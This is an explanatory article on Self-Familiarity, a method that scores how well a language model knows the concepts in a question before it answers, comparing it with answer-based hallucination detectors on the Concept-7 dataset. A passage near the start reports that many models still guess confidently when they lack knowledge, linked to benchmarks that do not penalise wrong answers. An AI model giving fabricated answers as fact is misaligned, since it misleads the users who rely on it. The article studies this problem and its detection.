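# Self-Familiarity: checking whether a language model knows the concepts in a question before it answers

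## Why check a question before answering it

Self-Familiarity is a method for estimating, before a language model answers a question, how likely the answer is to be false. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The method picks out the named concepts in a question, such as a drug, an event or a legal doctrine, and measures how well the model knows each one. If the score is too low, the system withholds the answer or looks up background information first.

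*Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (Luo, Xiao and Ma, 2024) introduces the problem with an example. A user told GPT-3.5, a model then used in ChatGPT, that they were writing a paper on Skytrofa, a drug that treats short stature in people who secrete too little growth hormone. GPT-3.5 replied that Skytrofa was a medication for autoimmune pulmonary alveolar proteinosis, a rare disease in which surfactant builds up in the air sacs of the lungs. The reply is fluent and specific, so a reader who did not already know the drug would have little reason to doubt it.

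Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no basis in fact. One cause is a lack of knowledge. GPT-3.5 had probably learned little or nothing about Skytrofa, which was new at the time, but it produced plausible text anyway. A model can also learn something false, such as a popular misconception repeated many times in its training text. Or it can reason badly from correct facts, as when it has the correct dates of two treaties but miscounts the years between them.

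Self-Familiarity addresses only hallucinations that come from missing knowledge. Luo and colleagues state that it cannot handle those that come from false beliefs or flawed reasoning. For example, a model that has learned a myth about a famous battle is still familiar with the battle, so the check would let the question through.

The authors added this restriction to the paper's abstract and introduction in the second version. Luo, Xiao and Ma (2023) posted the first version under the same title in September 2023, presented the method as a remedy for hallucination in general, and tested it on four models: Vicuna-13b, Falcon-7b, MPT-7b and Alpaca-7b. The second version appeared in November 2024 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. It added a fifth model, Llama-2-13b-chat, but the authors did not update the count of four in the abstract. All five are small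 models whose weights anyone can download. The method needs close control over how a model generates text, so the authors left out models that companies offer only through a remote interface.

### Do current models still guess?

Far larger models have since replaced these, and many of them still guess when they do not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 open-answer questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. They cover law, health, business, software and other fields. The benchmark's "hallucination rate", defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves aside every question that the model got right. Of the rest, it gives the share on which the model offered a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or none:

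$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists November figures of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) listed 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

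These percentages are shares of the questions each model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the remaining 42%, or fewer than five wrong answers per hundred questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the same calculation, using its net score of 48 (correct answers minus incorrect ones, per hundred), gives about 17.

Knowing more does not by itself stop a model from guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra answers more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, yet it guesses on more than half of the questions it fails. One reason may be how developers test models. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that the major benchmarks reward correct answers without penalizing wrong ones, which gives models, and the laboratories training them, an incentive to attempt every question. Guessing rates can fall, though. On an earlier set of questions,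 Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. An outside check would have few guesses to catch in a model with a rate as low as Gemini 4 Argon's 4%.

AA-Omniscience tests models on particular facts, and a model can know a concept well but lack the fact it needs to answer. The rates are therefore good evidence that models still guess, but weaker evidence that unfamiliar concepts cause the guessing.

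### How a language model assigns probabilities

Many methods for catching hallucinations, including Self-Familiarity, rely on the probabilities a language model assigns to words. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Under *greedy search*, it always picks the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer each time. Under *sampling*, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the answer varies from run to run.

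The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, write this for a question $Q$ of $k$ tokens and an answer $A$ of $a$ tokens as

$$P(A \mid Q) = \prod_{j=k+1}^{k+a} P(q_j \mid q_1, \dots, q_{j-1})$$

Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.36. Longer answers have smaller products simply because they contain more factors, so detectors usually take the logarithm of each probability and average the results. Here the average is about −0.34. Reversing the sign and undoing the logarithm gives the answer's *perplexity*, about 1.4, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between at each step. A low perplexity means that the model assigned high probabilities to the answer's tokens,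 but the answer can still be false.

### Detectors that judge a finished answer

Most earlier work on hallucination in open conversation used post-hoc detectors, which judge one answer or several sampled answers after the model has written them. Some of these detectors look facts up. CRITIC, for example, gives the model search engine results so that it can correct its answer. Luo and colleagues wanted a zero-resource method, which needs no search engine, database or reference text, because some users cannot access or pay for these resources. Such a method has to rely on evidence from the model itself.

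Checking the probabilities of the words in an answer takes the least computation. A detector can compute the perplexity of the whole answer or use only the probability of its least likely token. Both methods assume that a model assigns lower probabilities to details it makes up.

Agreement between answers is another kind of evidence. SelfCheckGPT, published in 2023 by Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales, popularized this approach. It samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they support or contradict the main one. A model that has learned what Skytrofa treats should name the same condition every time, but one that is inventing an answer may name a different condition in each sample. The method fails when the model repeats the same invention. Luo and colleagues also object that SelfCheckGPT's original tests covered only biographies. A later variant, Self-Detection,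 rewords the question several times, groups the answers by similarity and measures how scattered they are.

A detector can also show the model the answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of "Yes" or "No" as the score. A simpler version is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number.

Li and colleagues sort detectors by how much access to the model they need. Black-box detectors, such as SelfCheckGPT, use only text. Gray-box detectors also use token probabilities, and white-box detectors use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while choosing a token. Their benchmark, OpenHalDet, tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four open models, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, labels each answer as correct or hallucinated. The main measure is the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score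 than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

The figures below are Li and colleagues' average AUCs for question answering.

| Detector | Evidence used | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Word probabilities | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore version) | Agreement between samples | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
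| Self-evaluation | Model's verdict on its answer | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| SAPLMA | Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Perplexity does better than self-evaluation on both Llama models and worse on both Qwen models, so a developer who chose a detector using one family could easily choose wrongly for the other. Results also vary by task. SAPLMA reached 0.93 at spotting faulty tool calls by Llama-3.1-8B, but no detector got above 0.70 on summaries with any of the four models. Stated confidence worked poorly, averaging 0.58 over all tasks on Llama-3.2-3B, against 0.68 to 0.69 for the detectors that compare samples. These models are small, and the results may not carry over to the largest commercial ones. Still, three years after SelfCheckGPT, detectors that use only text or probabilities rank many false answers as safer than true ones.

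### The argument for checking the question

Luo and colleagues propose pre-detection instead, which estimates the risk from the user's instruction before the model writes an answer. They compare this to a person noticing that a subject is unfamiliar and declining to discuss it. They object that post-hoc detectors need an answer to check and so cannot stop the model from writing it. They add that catching one false answer about Skytrofa does not guarantee that the model won't give a different one next time.

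Protecting users from hallucinated answers is a weak reason to check the question first, because a system can also write an answer, keep it hidden and release it only if a detector scores it well enough. Li and colleagues list this kind of use, *selective prediction*, among the established applications of hallucination detectors. Self-Familiarity also has to generate text before it reaches a decision, since it has the model explain each concept and then try to recover the concept's name from the explanation. In practice, the two approaches differ in how much computation they need, how robust they are and what information they can give the user about the source of the problem.

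Luo and colleagues estimate that, per question, sampling ten answers generates at most 2,000 tokens, Self-Familiarity 650, a self-judged answer 400 and a perplexity score 200. These figures make Self-Familiarity look slightly more efficient than it is, because its 650 tokens come on top of any answer that follows, while the 200 tokens for the perplexity score are the answer itself, which the system would have written anyway. Pre-detection therefore uses fewer tokens than sampling but more than reading word probabilities.

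Pre-detection becomes more attractive as answers get longer. Checking one concept takes the same amount of compute whether the answer is a paragraph or ten pages, while sampling ten answers takes more compute as their length grows. The user also waits less once the question has passed the check, because the system can display the answer as the model writes it. But a question with many concepts needs many checks, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this can substantially increase the running time.

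The argument from robustness is better. Luo and colleagues point out that the scores of post-hoc detectors shift with the length and style of the answer, which makes it hard to set one threshold for all questions. For example, a one-token answer, "Yes", with a probability of 0.7 has a perplexity of about 1.43. A 30-token answer in which a made-up disease name has a probability of 0.05 and each of the other 29 tokens has 0.95 has a perplexity of only about 1.16, because perplexity averages over all the tokens and most of them are predictable. Any threshold that rejects the second answer also rejects the first, even if "Yes" is correct. Looking only at the least probable token would catch the made-up name, but it would also penalize long answers for a single unusual word.

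The wording of the question causes similar problems. Luo and colleagues give the example "Can sound travel in a vacuum?", which a user could also put as a statement for the model to judge. Both forms require the same knowledge, but the model may reply to them quite differently. Self-Familiarity avoids this problem by scoring each concept with the same standard prompts, however the user phrased the question. Its results still vary between models, but on Luo and colleagues' own test set they varied much less than those of the post-hoc detectors.

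Pre-detection can also identify the concept that the model does not know. A poor perplexity score applies to the whole answer, so it does not show what to look up. Li and colleagues mention detectors that judge single sentences, facts or entities, but these locate the error in the answer, while the gap in the model's knowledge may concern something in the question. Luo and colleagues give the example of Beyfortus, a drug that protects infants against respiratory syncytial virus. When asked about its use, Vicuna-13b described a treatment for type 2 diabetes. Self-Familiarity scored "Beyfortus" below the threshold, which identified it as the term to search for. Given the search result, Vicuna-13b described the drug correctly.

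## How the familiarity score is calculated

Self-Familiarity scores each concept in a question separately, averages the scores, and compares the average with a threshold, *h*.

### Extracting the concepts

Luo and colleagues used GPT-3.5, not the tested model, to find the concepts in each question. They told it the question's domain, such as medicine or law, and asked it to list the named entities and leave out ordinary nouns.

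Programs that extract names often break long ones into pieces, so "2023 United States debt-ceiling crisis" may come out as "2023", "United States" and "debt-ceiling crisis". Self-Familiarity goes through the pieces in order and joins two neighbors whenever the joined phrase appears in the question. It then drops any concept that is among the 10,000 most frequent words in Wiktionary, on the assumption that the model knows words such as "year" and "age".

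These rules work better for drugs and historical events than for technical terms that look like everyday words. In contract law, "consideration" means what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. The word is not a proper name and is probably common enough that the filter would drop it, so a model that knows nothing about the doctrine could answer without being checked. The paper's example question, "Can sound travel in a vacuum?", also contains no named entity.

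Luo and colleagues acknowledge that concept extraction can fail, and they found it difficult on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. For those questions, they skipped extraction, had the model answer the question, and scored how well it could recover the question from the answer. This variant needs a finished answer, so it is no longer pre-detection.

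Because it uses GPT-3.5, the method is also "zero-resource" only in a narrow sense. GPT-3.5 only picks out phrases, and no step looks up facts about the concepts. But GPT-3.5 was a paid outside service, the kind of dependence the authors wanted to avoid. A name-extraction program running on the user's own computer could replace it, though the authors did not test how much this would reduce accuracy. Extraction errors do seem to hurt performance. When the authors supplied the concept directly, the AUC rose on four of the five models, for example from 0.927 to 0.966 on Vicuna-13b, although the prompt in that test also named the domain.

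### Explaining a concept and guessing its name

In the next step, Concept Guessing, the system asks the model to explain the concept in one short paragraph, and the model writes up to 200 tokens by greedy search. The system then replaces the concept's words in the explanation with "..." so that the model can't copy the name. Finally, it shows the model the masked text and asks what the text is related to.

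A free reply is hard to grade. A model that recognizes Pepsi might write "Coca-Cola's biggest competitor", which is right but does not contain the name. The system therefore looks for the most probable reply that does contain the name, and uses that reply's probability score as the familiarity score. For a concept $c_i$,

$$s_i = \max_{R \text{ contains } c_i} \text{score}(R \mid \text{masked explanation of } c_i)$$

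In the authors' illustration, three replies containing "Operation Overload" score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the concept gets 0.5.

There are too many possible replies to check them all, so *beam search* keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial replies, extends each by one token in every possible way, and again keeps only the most probable. If the required name is improbable, ordinary beam search will usually discard every reply that contains it. *Constrained beam search* avoids this by grouping partial replies by how much of the name they contain and reserving places for each group. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues developed it in *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search* (2016) to make image captions mention particular objects.

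Hugging Face's *Guiding Text Generation with Constrained Beam Search in 🤗 Transformers* gives an example in which a sentence beginning with "The" must include "is fast". The search keeps three partial sentences at a time, and at one point these are "The is fast", "The dog is" and "The dog and". "The is fast" already contains the phrase but is improbable. The search can extend "The dog is" in the next step to "The dog is fast", which contains the phrase and makes sense. Luo and colleagues kept 30 partial replies, limited each to 15 tokens, and accepted the concept's name in lower case, upper case or with initial capitals.

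Papay and Klinger (2026) point out in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* that beam search is approximate. It ranks partial replies by the tokens so far, so it can drop the beginning of the reply that would have scored highest. In Self-Familiarity, this error can only make the familiarity score too low, because the true best reply scores at least as high as the best one found.

Luo and colleagues show three cases in detail. One is "ink wash painting", which the model correctly described as an East Asian style that uses black ink and water. The best reply named the style in a natural sentence and scored 0.9603.

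The "Nahel Merzouk protests" took place in France in 2023, after a police officer killed a 17-year-old. The model instead described protests in Morocco in 2017 over a fishmonger crushed in a garbage truck. This description resembles real protests in Morocco's Rif region, so it led the model toward a different event. The best reply was "demonstrations that took place nahel merzouk protests", with the name added at the end, and it scored 0.6075.

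Beyfortus, the drug that Vicuna-13b had described to a user as a diabetes treatment, scored 0.681, which was low enough to trigger the web search that corrected the model's answer. When asked to explain the name, the model called it a hypothetical term combining "beyond" and "fortune". It then guessed "beyondwealth", and the constrained search again added the required name where it made no sense.

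### What the score measures

The score covers the whole reply, not just the name in it. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2023) also describes it as the probability of the response sequence. Luo and colleagues do not say whether they adjust this probability for the length of the reply, but they probably do, judging by their numbers. Without an adjustment, the score would be the product of the token probabilities, which cannot exceed the smallest of them. The reply about Nahel Merzouk could then score 0.6075 only if the model gave "nahel" a probability of at least 0.6 right after "demonstrations that took place", which is very unlikely.

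The score is more plausibly a geometric mean over the reply's $T$ tokens, where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$:

$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

For a reply of 20 tokens, a mean of 0.6075 corresponds to a total probability of about 0.00005, which is easier to believe. Hugging Face's *Generation* documentation describes the same length adjustment in a common software library, where beam search divides a reply's log-probability by its length by default. Luo and colleagues do not say that they used this library.

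If this is right, the familiarity score is 1 divided by the perplexity of the best reply containing the name. As with perplexity, predictable words then dilute the effect of an improbable name. If a reply has 14 tokens with probability 0.95 and a one-token name with probability 0.05, its score is 0.78. If the name instead takes up two of the 15 tokens, each with probability 0.05, the score is 0.64. This would explain why concepts the model clearly does not know still score above 0.6. A score of 0.68 therefore does not mean there is a 68% chance that the model knows the concept.

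The dilution is less serious here than in a detector that checks finished answers, because the replies are short and all respond to the same prompt. But the 15-token limit may not apply to the published cases, since the reply about ink wash painting has 19 words and therefore at least 19 tokens.

### Combining several concepts

When a question contains several concepts, Self-Familiarity gives the most weight to the one it treats as rarest. It looks up how each word in the concept's name ranks by frequency in Wiktionary, where rank 1 is the most common. A word that is missing from the list or begins with a capital letter gets the last rank. For a concept with $M_i$ words, whose ranks are $p_{i1}, p_{i2}, \dots$, the frequency score is

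$$f_i = \prod_{j=1}^{M_i} e^{-p_{ij}/100}$$

A lower value means a rarer concept. The system sorts the concepts from rarest to commonest and gives them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If $\theta_i$ is a concept's place in this order, the familiarity score of the whole question is

$$s_f = \frac{\sum_i 2^{-\theta_i} s_i}{\sum_i 2^{-\theta_i}}$$

Dividing the weights by their sum makes them add up to 1. Two concepts then get weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and three get 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

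Suppose a user asks whether any artist has depicted the Nahel Merzouk protests in an ink wash painting. The protests count as rarer than ink wash painting because "Nahel" and "Merzouk" both get the last rank. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the published scores, with an illustrative threshold of 0.75.

| Concepts in the question | Calculation | Score | Decision at h = 0.75 |
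|---|---|---|---|
| Nahel Merzouk protests | 0.6075 | 0.608 | Withhold |
| The protests and ink wash painting | 2/3 × 0.6075 + 1/3 × 0.9603 | 0.725 | Withhold |
| The same two, plus another concept scoring 0.9603 | 4/7 × 0.6075 + 3/7 × 0.9603 | 0.759 | Answer |

Adding one more familiar concept is enough for the question to pass, even though the model still has no knowledge of the protests. The effect is limited because the rarest concept always has more than half the weight. The score stays below 0.784 however many familiar concepts the user adds.

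The limit does not help if the unfamiliar concept is not the one ranked rarest, which is likely when its name is short. The frequency formula multiplies exponentials, which amounts to adding the words' ranks, so every extra word makes a concept count as rarer. In the question "Does Beyfortus prevent Respiratory Syncytial Virus?", the virus's name has three capitalized words and the drug's has one, so the virus counts as rarer and gets 2/3 of the weight. If the model scored the virus at 0.9603, the combined score would be 0.867, even though Beyfortus alone scores 0.681.

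Using the lowest concept score instead of an average would solve both problems. Luo and colleagues tested this change on Vicuna-13b, along with other changes to the method.

| Version | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.927 | 0.868 |
| Lowest concept score only | 0.902 | 0.808 |
| Rarest concept's score only | 0.921 | 0.866 |
| Concepts ordered by position in the question | 0.926 | 0.860 |
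| Common words not dropped | 0.923 | 0.856 |
| Fragments not joined | 0.918 | 0.856 |

Using the lowest score did clearly worse, while using only the rarest concept made about one fewer correct decision across the 515 test questions. But GPT-3.5 wrote these questions under instructions not to involve a second concept. Any other concept the extractor found was probably incidental or a fragment, so a low score for it would often have been a false alarm. The comparison is weak evidence about questions that combine a familiar concept with an unfamiliar one, where the lowest score may be safer.

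### Setting the threshold

Some models produce higher scores than others, so Luo and colleagues set *h* separately for each model. They used questions about 192 concepts that they assumed every model knows, chosen with the help of Wikipedia's list of popular pages. They then applied *bootstrapping*, drawing many random samples from the same data, with repetition, to see how much a result varies. This gave a "95% threshold interval", and they used its midpoint as *h*.

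The paper does not define this interval further or list the thresholds. If the interval spans the middle 95% of the scores for well-known concepts, its midpoint falls well inside that range, and the system will refuse many questions it could answer. If the interval instead estimates the score that 95% of well-known concepts exceed, the system will refuse about one such question in 20.

Either way, *h* depends only on concepts that the model is supposed to know, so a developer can set it without collecting examples of hallucinations. But the procedure does not control how many unfamiliar concepts pass the check. Raising *h* would catch more of them but also withhold more good answers.

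### Two ways a score can mislead

A model can still recover a concept's name from a false explanation. If a user asks about the "Lisbon Grain Accord", a treaty that never existed, the model could use the words alone to describe an agreement signed in Portugal's capital to regulate trade in wheat. Masking removes "Lisbon", "Grain" and "Accord" from the explanation but leaves the paraphrases, from which the model may well rebuild the name.

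The masking in the published cases is also incomplete. The masked explanation of ink wash painting still contains "ink" four times and "painting" once, and that of the Nahel Merzouk protests still contains "protests" once. A model can therefore recover a descriptive name more easily than an arbitrary one like "Beyfortus", even when it is equally unfamiliar with both concepts.

A true explanation can also be too general to identify the concept. "An Italian composer of the Baroque period who wrote concertos and sonatas" fits dozens of people. The model may know much more about the composer, but the prompt asks for only one short paragraph, and the score depends on which details the model includes. Synonyms may also lower the score, because the search requires the user's term, such as "myocardial infarction", even if the model would normally say "heart attack".

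### Computing cost and access to the model

Luo and colleagues estimate a maximum of 650 tokens per concept, with 200 for the explanation and 450 (30 × 15) for the search. Three concepts need up to 1,950 tokens, nearly as many as the 2,000 for a detector that samples ten answers. The estimate doesn't include the call to GPT-3.5.

The estimate also assumes that the search keeps 30 partial replies in total. The original algorithm by Anderson and colleagues keeps a separate set for each stage of the required phrase, so a three-word name needs four sets. With 30 replies in each set, the search would use up to 1,800 tokens and the whole check up to 2,000. The user would wait less time than if these tokens were generated one by one, because the hardware can extend many partial replies at once.

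The search is also why the researchers excluded models available only through an API, an interface for sending text to a model on a company's servers. Constrained beam search needs the probability of a required token even when the model would almost never choose it. An API usually returns finished text, sometimes with probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, and these will rarely include a name the model does not know.

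Access has since become more restricted. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which commercial models return token probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave up to 20 alternatives for each token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give at most five, and only in some configurations. Google removed the feature from Gemini in version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude has never offered it.

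A developer could build a text-only version by asking the model to guess the concept several times and counting how often it is right. The developer would again have to decide whether "Coca-Cola's biggest competitor" counts as "Pepsi", though a second model could make that judgment. Luo and colleagues did not test such a version, so their results apply only to models whose weights the developer can run.

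## Concept-7 and the comparison with detectors that read the answer

Luo and colleagues tested Self-Familiarity on Concept-7, a dataset built for the purpose. Earlier test sets gave detectors ready-made answers to judge. Luo and colleagues objected that a given model might never write those answers. Concept-7 contains only questions, and a detector has to pick out the ones about concepts the model does not know.

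### The concepts and their labels

Concept-7 has 180 test concepts from medicine, finance, music, art, law, physics and history. Of these, 106 are real, and the authors invented the other 74, based on real ones, to balance familiar and unfamiliar concepts. GPT-3.5 wrote two open-ended questions and one yes-or-no question about each concept. The authors dropped the questions that did not mention the concept, which left 515 of 540.

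Invented concepts count as unfamiliar to every model. For the real ones, each model wrote an explanation, and GPT-4 compared it with a reference text and graded it from 1 to 9. A grade of 7 or more requires essential details that a reader could not work out from the name alone, while a wrong explanation gets 3 or less. A concept counts as familiar if its grade is above 5, and the authors decided by hand whether concepts with a grade of 5 were familiar. For Vicuna-13b, three crowd workers also graded each concept, and their average grade gave a second set of labels.

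Concept-7 gives each question the label of its concept. Luo and colleagues call a question about an unfamiliar concept a "hallucinatory instruction", but nobody graded the models' answers to the 515 questions. A model could explain a drug correctly but give the wrong dose, and Concept-7 would still treat the question as safe. If a model correctly replied that it has no record of an invented treaty, Concept-7 would still treat that question as hallucinatory.

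An AUC of 0.9 on Concept-7 means a method is good at finding concepts the model explains badly, which may be easier than finding false answers. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark that tests detectors on models' responses, the best detector reached an AUC of only 0.688 over 600 responses.

The labels also favor Self-Familiarity, because they depend on how well the model explains a concept, and Self-Familiarity scores the model's explanation of that same concept. A post-hoc detector must use the model's answer to a narrower question, and that answer may be little more than "Yes".

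### How the authors adapted the other detectors

The paper compares Self-Familiarity with eight other methods and treats each one's output as a familiarity score. Three of these methods use the token probabilities of a single answer that the model generates by greedy search. Greedy-Perplexity uses the answer's perplexity, Greedy-AvgLogp uses the average log-probability of its tokens, and Greedy-MinLogp uses the lowest log-probability among them.

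Two more detectors have the model write ten answers and measure how similar they are. Sample-BERTScore compares the answers token by token, using numerical representations of meaning, while Sample-SentenceScore uses one representation for each whole answer. Both find the answer most like the others and use its average similarity to them as the score.

*Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-Detection, which compares a model's answers to reworded versions of a question. In one example, ChatGPT named two different lyricists for the same Indian patriotic song when the wording of the question changed, and both were wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

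The original Self-Detection method also measures how improbable the question is under the model, and a classifier trained on labeled questions combines this with the agreement between answers. Luo and colleagues describe only the agreement part. On Vicuna-13b, dropping the question's probability lowered Self-Detection's results on all six of Zhao and colleagues' test sets. Leaving out the classifier is reasonable when comparing methods that need no labeled examples. But the question's probability would have been a useful baseline on its own, because it is a form of pre-detection that requires no generated text.

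The last two methods ask the model directly. Forward-Self asks the model whether the answer it just wrote is correct. Forward-Inference asks, before the model answers, whether it is familiar with all the concepts in the question, and uses the probability of its yes-or-no reply. This makes Forward-Inference a pre-detection method too, and it needs at most 15 tokens.

### Results

The table shows the AUCs of Self-Familiarity and four of the other methods on the 515 questions.

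| Method | Vicuna-13b | Llama-2-13b | Falcon-7b | MPT-7b | Alpaca-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Familiarity | 0.927 | 0.909 | 0.926 | 0.921 | 0.918 |
| Greedy-Perplexity | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.697 | 0.639 | 0.701 |
| Sample-BERTScore | 0.872 | 0.775 | 0.666 | 0.724 | 0.650 |
| Self-Detection | 0.765 | 0.517 | 0.532 | 0.530 | 0.523 |
| Forward-Inference | 0.809 | 0.322 | 0.511 | 0.638 | 0.520 |

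Self-Familiarity has the highest AUC on every model, and its AUC varies by only 0.018 between models, compared with 0.222 for Sample-BERTScore. Self-Detection does little better than guessing on four of the five models. It relies on the tested model to reword questions and compare answers, and the three 7b models may be too weak for this. Zhao and colleagues tested Self-Detection only on models of 13b or larger.

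The lead on Llama-2-13b is only 0.024. The three questions about a concept share a label, so the set has closer to 180 independent observations than 515. With 180 observations, an AUC of about 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the lead could be due to chance. The paper reports no margins of error.

The Greedy-Perplexity results are also odd. Perplexity depends only on the average log-probability, so Greedy-Perplexity and Greedy-AvgLogp should rank the questions identically and have the same AUC, but on Llama-2-13b they score 0.885 and 0.720. The two methods must differ in some way that the paper does not describe. For example, the perplexity calculation may have included the question's tokens, in which case an unfamiliar name in the question would raise the perplexity directly.

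Self-Familiarity does not lead on every measure. Sample-SentenceScore's scores had a higher Pearson correlation with the 1-to-9 grades on Llama-2-13b, at 0.636 against 0.598, and on Vicuna-13b with the crowd workers' grades, at 0.543 against 0.526. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none. Self-Familiarity still had the highest AUC under the crowd workers' grades, at 0.892.

### How much comes from isolating the concept

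Self-Familiarity works on concepts that GPT-3.5 has already extracted, while the other methods get the whole question. A second experiment removes this difference by giving every method the concept itself. Methods that normally judge an answer judge the model's explanation of the concept instead. The table shows Self-Familiarity's lead in AUC over the best other method in each experiment.

| Model | Lead with whole questions | Lead with concepts only |
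|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13b | 0.055 | 0.046 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.024 | 0.070 |
| Falcon-7b | 0.229 | 0.105 |
| MPT-7b | 0.185 | 0.102 |
| Alpaca-7b | 0.217 | 0.029 |

Self-Familiarity's lead roughly halves on Falcon-7b and MPT-7b and almost disappears on Alpaca-7b. Much of its advantage on these models therefore seems to come from isolating the concept, which a developer could combine with any detector. For example, a system could extract the concept, have the model explain it ten times and use BERTScore to compare the explanations. That method had AUCs of 0.802 to 0.920 when given the concept, though it generates about three times as many tokens as Self-Familiarity.

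Forward-Inference, which simply asks the model, also worked much better with a single concept. On Llama-2-13b, its AUC rose from 0.322, which is worse than guessing, to 0.853. Its accuracy was slightly lower than Self-Familiarity's (0.861 against 0.878), but its correlation with the grades was higher (0.766 against 0.642). On Vicuna-13b, its AUC was 0.902. It remained close to guessing on Falcon-7b and MPT-7b, so Concept Guessing has a clearer advantage on models that cannot reliably report what they know. The paper does not test a version of Forward-Inference that extracts the concepts from a question and asks about each one.

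### Why a good ranking can give bad decisions

AUC measures only how well a method ranks the questions. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, which was set for every method in the same way as for Self-Familiarity. This worked badly for many of the other methods. For example, Greedy-Perplexity has an AUC of 0.867 on Vicuna-13b but an accuracy of 0.497, about the same as random guessing.

The paper also gives each method's F1 score. If TP is the number of familiar items a method accepts, FP the number of unfamiliar items it accepts, and FN the number of familiar items it refuses, then

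$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The reported accuracy and F1 are enough to work out several counts that the paper does not list. If a model knows a share $p$ of the concepts and a method accepts every concept, the method's accuracy is $p$ and its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. In the concept-only experiment on MPT-7b, Greedy-AvgLogp and Greedy-MinLogp both have an accuracy of 0.383 and an F1 of 0.554, which fits this pattern, so MPT-7b knew 38.3% of the 180 concepts, or 69. These must be the familiar concepts, because the unfamiliar group includes the 74 invented ones. The same calculation gives 86 familiar concepts for Vicuna-13b, or 89 with the crowd workers' labels.

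On MPT-7b, Greedy-Perplexity refused every question, including all the hallucinatory ones, because its threshold was too strict. Its F1 is 0, which happens when a method accepts no familiar items, and its accuracy of 0.616 matches the share of questions about unfamiliar concepts. Luo and colleagues interpret the F1 of 0 the opposite way, writing that the method "fails to detect any hallucinated instructions".

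On Vicuna-13b, Greedy-Perplexity's threshold was too lenient. Of the 515 questions, 270 concern concepts that Vicuna-13b does not know, and the method let about 256 of them through. This may be because perplexity has no upper limit, so a few very uncertain answers about well-known concepts could stretch the threshold interval until its midpoint exceeds the perplexity of most answers, including false ones.

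The table gives the same calculation for Self-Familiarity.

| Model | Familiar questions refused | Unfamiliar questions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13b | 46 of 245 (19%) | 22 of 270 (8%) |
| MPT-7b | 26 of 198 (13%) | 51 of 317 (16%) |

These error rates are much lower than those of the other methods, but needless refusals could still be a problem in ordinary use. More than half of the questions in Concept-7 concern unfamiliar concepts. If only 50 of every 1,000 questions from real users did, then at Vicuna-13b's rates the system would correctly stop 46 of them and needlessly refuse about 178 others, so four out of five refusals would be mistakes. The real proportion of mistaken refusals may be lower, because people often ask about better-known concepts than those in Concept-7.

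The thresholds of the other methods may also have changed between experiments. Self-Detection's accuracy and F1 on Vicuna-13b imply that it refused all 515 questions in the experiment with GPT-4's labels but accepted all 515 in the one with the crowd workers' labels. Changing the labels should not affect a method's decisions, and the paper does not explain the difference. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it is safer for comparing the methods.

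### Does the method only detect invented names?

Most of the unfamiliar concepts in Concept-7 are invented (74 of 94 for Vicuna-13b). A method could therefore score well just by detecting made-up names, even if it couldn't tell whether the model knows a real but obscure drug.

The counts of familiar concepts let us check this. A perfect test of whether a concept is real would accept all 106 real concepts and refuse all 74 invented ones. But 86 of the real concepts are familiar to Vicuna-13b, so the test would be wrong about the other 20 and have an accuracy of 160/180, or 0.889. The table compares this test with Self-Familiarity in the concept-only experiment.

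| Model | Real concepts the model does not know | Accuracy of a perfect real-or-invented test | Accuracy of Self-Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13b | 20 | 0.889 | 0.928 |
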